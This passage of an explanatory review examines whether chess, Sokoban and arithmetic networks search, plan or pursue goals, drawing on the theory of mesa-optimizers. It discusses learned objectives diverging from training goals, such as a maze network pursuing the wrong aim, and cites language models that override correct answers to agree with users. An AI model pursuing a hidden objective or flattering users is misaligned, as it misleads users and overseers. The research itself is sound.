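To measure how much the results depend on Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues removed BT5 at the early stage, before the seven rounds, and gave the language model the same position as a written list of pieces. The last column gives the share of 1,000 tactical positions in which the first move lowered the winning chance by less than 10 percentage points.

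| Version | Elo | First move without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| With BT5 | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without BT5, board as text | 514 | 9.7% |
| With BT5, without the training on board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The 514 rating is not a measurement of playing strength. Another model in the study received the same rating after losing all 32 of its games, and a player that loses every game could be any amount weaker than its opponents. Results on the tactical positions are a better guide, and they show that the language model had almost no chess skill left without BT5. But BT5's internal state was of no use until the language model had learned to read it.

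Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) compares the 514 rating of the version without BT5 with the finished Queen's 2697. This exaggerates the effect of removing BT5, because the version without it never went through the seven rounds. A like-for-like comparison would use 1782 instead of 2697. Novaknown also gives the paper's rating for BT5 alone, 2987, which is 290 points above the finished Queen's.

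Queen could therefore be a slightly inaccurate copy of BT5's policy with an explanation attached. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and Queen chose a different move from BT5 in 53.8% of them. They concluded that Queen doesn't simply reproduce the policy. But a slightly inaccurate copy would also disagree often in such positions, because a small error is enough to change the choice. Positions in which BT5 strongly prefers one move would be a better test.

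Queen's written variations may also contribute less to its choice of move than they appear to. In one full example in the paper, the text describes the position in general terms, names queen to c2 as the best move, and only then gives variations. Those variations can't have influenced the choice, because the model writes from left to right. Comparing Queen's usual play with its play when it must name a move immediately would show how much the written analysis helps.

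## Whether the network searches, plans or pursues a goal

A chess network might choose its moves using many learned patterns, a learned algorithm that works out the consequences of moves, or a mixture of the two. Researchers disagree about which description best fits neural networks, partly because they have studied different networks and different evidence.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that large transformers are a technique for "general algorithm approximation" and do more than recognise statistical patterns. Their evidence is that the network comes close to Stockfish's evaluations even in new positions. A transformer can therefore approximate the results of a search, but it may reach them by quite different steps.

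Jenner and colleagues base their claim on the internals of Leela's T82 network. Earlier studies had mostly found learned algorithms in models that researchers had trained for that purpose, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. Leela's developers trained T82 to play chess well, so Jenner and colleagues regard its look-ahead as proof that complex algorithms can arise in networks that nobody trained to demonstrate them. They connect this finding to the theory of learned optimization and suggest using Leela to study the risks that the theory describes.

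### Arithmetic by heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the components that produce the answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough for most of the model's accuracy.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems it applies to fell from about 95% by an average of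 29 percentage points.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to memorised answers or a general algorithm. The contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than the name suggests, because a neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if the model has already computed something about the result. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't use the usual digit-by-digit method. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read single digits might work differently.

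*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* places Leela between these findings. In many of T82's forgotten puzzles, the network looks ahead along the winning line and this affects its move probabilities, but a preference for safer moves outweighs the effect.

### What makes a system an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. "Search" is broader here than in chess programming, because the options need not form a tree of moves.

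Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer compared ways of doing so and the cap doesn't. Similarly, a network that wins most of its chess games may be a product of optimization without being an optimizer itself. They call the training process the base optimizer, and a trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training.

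If a chess network pursues a goal, that goal would almost have to differ from its training objective. Training rewards DeepMind's transformers for predicting Stockfish's evaluations and Leela's policy for matching the visit counts of a search. Neither objective is to win the game the network is playing. If a network does represent winning as an aim, it learned to do so because that helped with prediction.

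In DeepMind's system, the program around the network goes through every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. This fits the definition of optimization almost word for word, but programmers wrote that step, and learned optimization would require something like it inside the trained network.

### An early prediction about chess

Hubinger and colleagues expected chess to be hard to play well with heuristics alone, and noted that the best programs of the time relied on a hand-written tree search. They wrote that an ordinary network that learned to play chess well by estimating the value of each action would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. DeepMind's largest transformer does estimate the value of each action, although it learned from Stockfish's labels instead of by trial and error.

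A simple model explains their expectation. Suppose a task has *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training can apply a total amount of optimization *P*, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The network can also apply an amount *x* itself whenever it runs, but training has to spend *f*(*x*) to make it capable of this. Each situation then receives:

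(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 20*x*. With 10 kinds of situation, the total is 100 − *x*, so training does best to produce pure heuristics. With 100 kinds, the total is 10 + 0.8*x*, so it rises as the network does more of its own optimization. This is because training has to divide its effort among all the situations, while the network can apply all of its optimization to the current one.

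Chess positions have a lot in common, and a pattern for back-rank mates, for example, is useful in many games. The model assumes that no two situations share a policy, so it may overstate how much the enormous number of chess positions favours a network that searches. A fixed number of layers also limits *x*. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they expected limits on computing time to favour heuristics. The strength of today's networks suggests that heuristics carry over between chess positions much better than the model assumes, unless the networks contain a tree search that nobody has found.

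### Five criteria

Searching, planning and pursuing a goal involve several properties that a network could have separately:

1. The network represents future moves.
2. These representations affect its choice.
3. It compares alternatives.
4. It represents an objective and uses it to make the comparison.
5. It keeps to a plan from one move to the next.

A network is an optimizer only if it compares alternatives by an objective. It could do this without representing future moves or keeping a plan, for instance by scoring the current options directly.

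The best-supported claim is that T82 represents future moves, which probes can read from its internal state in most of the puzzles tested. This evidence comes from selected puzzles, covers only Leela, and doesn't show that the network represents the boards those moves lead to. Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's network may also look ahead, since it is similar in design and strength, but nobody seems to have published the same experiments on it.

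Patching and ablation show that T82 needs this information to choose its move. The chess studies don't test whether writing a different future move into the network changes its choice to match. The forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead can affect the probabilities without deciding the move.

### Comparing moves by an objective

BT4 uses largely separate features for its leading candidate moves, and T82 can represent two lines in one forward pass. Neither result shows that these networks compare moves by their consequences. Any network that picks the highest of several scores compares options in a weak sense. This includes image classifiers, which Hubinger and colleagues say are generally not optimizers.

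The network could compare moves by their consequences without exchanging information between lines of play. It could evaluate where each candidate move leads and let the output layer pick the best. To establish this, researchers would need to show that the score of every serious candidate depends on an evaluation of its own continuation. So far they have shown this kind of dependence mainly for the winning move, and for pairs of moves in small groups of puzzles.

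The evidence that the network pursues a goal is weaker still. Leela's value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, so the network represents something like the aim of the game. But it may not use this estimate to choose a move, because the policy is a separate output that doesn't take the value as an input.

The forgotten puzzles are evidence against a close connection between the policy and the value output, because the policy doesn't select winning moves that the value output rates higher once they have been played. Either the network can't evaluate the resulting position as well before the move as after it, or it selects moves without relying on such an evaluation.

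Steering T82 away from safety changes its moves, but that doesn't show that the network has an objective either. Sandmann and colleagues derived the steering direction from the network's move probabilities, so steering could work by directly changing the probabilities of certain moves. A better test would alter the network's internal estimate of the result, for example so that a draw registers as a win, and check whether the policy then favours moves that lead to a draw.

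With DeepMind's move-value networks, the objective is explicit and it determines the choice, but the comparison takes place outside the network.

### Plans across several moves

None of these chess networks can store a plan, because none of their computation carries over to the next move. This is why DeepMind's network can switch aimlessly between different ways of winning.

The network could still carry out a plan over several moves, because the position reflects the moves already played. If a knight is halfway to a strong square, the network may rate continuing there as the best move, even with no record of how the knight got there. This would produce consistent play as long as the position clearly favours one continuation. When several are equally good, the network may switch away from the one it started.

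Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which T82 also finds the later moves, so those puzzles can't be used to measure this kind of consistency. Researchers could instead use ordinary positions with several good plans. They would read the network's expected next move with a probe and count how often the network plays that move after the opponent replies.

### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have traced planning much further in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks use a design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Three layers run three times before each step, and their internal state carries over to the next. Training rewards the network for solving puzzles but gives it no search procedure or model of the game.

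Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They note that the chess study by Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead but did not investigate planning in this wider sense.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together, the probes' outputs map the routes the network is about to take. In some examples, the network first maps out an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the map came to match the network's later behaviour more closely.

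They then tried to change the plan in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that follows it. The intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' vectors with random ones.

| Layer | Player's route changed | With random vectors | Box's route changed | With random vectors |
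|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave very uneven results, but the probes' vectors worked better in every layer. The intervention marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. The chess studies lack this kind of positive test.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network's layers hold 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them store routes. A channel for "box moves right", for example, is active on the squares from which a box will go right.

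Small sets of weights extend the routes square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes for the same box remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. They also found these mechanisms in four other networks. Strengthening the extension weights by a factor of 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

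The network also carries its plan from one step to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 route channels chosen at random, and the share fell by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the activity along a route works much like an estimate of its value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the route with the stronger activity. This value differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The route channels don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it connects the box and the target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this difference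 in timing to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

There is good evidence that the network compares routes and that its plan persists. The claim that it has an objective depends more on interpretation. The same numbers represent both the route and how good it is, and some directions have a built-in advantage in the competition. It is hard to settle whether that amounts to an explicitly represented objective, and Hubinger and colleagues say that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

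A plan is also easier to find in a Sokoban network than in a chess network, because Sokoban has no opponent. A Sokoban plan can be a single path across the grid, whereas a chess plan may need a different continuation for every reply. The DRC network also has memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned optimization. But memory may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a standard design without recurrent memory.

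### Are heuristics less goal-directed?

A chess network that plays well mostly through heuristics might seem to have less of a goal than a chess engine that searches. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast between plants, which carry out responses that evolution selected, and humans, who can pursue their own aims in situations that evolution never produced. They worry most about a system that competently pursues the wrong aim. In one of their examples, a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the doors are blue, it might reliably head for other red objects.

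Most errors of chess networks look like patterns applied where they don't fit, rather than steps towards some other aim. In Chess960, one network kept advancing its c- and d-pawns as if the pieces behind them were in their usual places. T82 gave up a mate in two for a retreat that left it almost five pawns behind, so the move wasn't a skilful pursuit of safety. The networks' fixed amount of computation and lack of a stored plan also suggest that such errors don't serve another aim.

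But a system doesn't need a stored plan to move consistently towards a result. If the opponent upsets the network's preparations, the next forward pass starts from the new position and usually produces another good move. Over a whole game, "it plays to win" predicts the network's behaviour far better than a list of its patterns would. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of aim, inferred from behaviour, a behavioral objective. They point out that even a bottle cap has the trivial behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The chess network's objective is more informative because it can be used to predict moves in positions nobody has seen before.

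Leela's training is another reason not to assume that a network trained to make quick judgments contains only simple heuristics. Its developers put the search in a separate program and trained the policy to suggest promising moves. Hubinger and colleagues expected such a built-in search to reduce the benefit of learning one, but T82 learned to look ahead anyway.

The claim therefore holds mainly for unfamiliar situations, where a network that relies on heuristics is less likely to find effective steps towards any aim. In familiar situations, its behaviour can be as goal-directed as a searching system's. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system a coherent aim, but added that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The chess networks give some reason to doubt that it is necessary, at least when the aim is inferred from behaviour.

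How goal-directed a network is also depends on how people use it. When the policy misses a sacrifice playing alone, it often finds the move with a search of eight positions. A short program can make the same network part of an optimizer with an explicit objective.

### From chess to models that answer questions

Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly and that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Chess has exact rules, a single aim and a result that anyone can check, whereas a model that answers questions handles many kinds of task, and what counts as a good answer varies.

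Exact rules alone don't seem to lead a network to learn a general algorithm. Arithmetic also has exact rules, yet Nikankin and colleagues found that language models use heuristics for it. Training may explain part of the difference, since T82 learned only chess, while arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns. The method used for one task is therefore weak evidence about the method used for another, even in the same network.

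Chess networks' lack of memory applies least to language models. A language model that writes out its reasoning can read what it has written, so a plan can persist in the text. Sandmann and colleagues compare such a model to Leela's policy, because it can guide a search through possible chains of reasoning and then be trained further on the successful ones.

Their finding about overridden solutions has closer parallels in language models. They cite studies in which a model's middle layers contained the right answer but its final layers replaced it, in one case because the prompt included false examples and in another because the model tended to agree with the user. A wrong answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it could not compute the right one.

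Look-ahead is also harder to test for outside chess puzzles, which have a known best line. Most questions have many acceptable answers and many ways of reaching them, so researchers would first have to find out which continuation the model might be representing.
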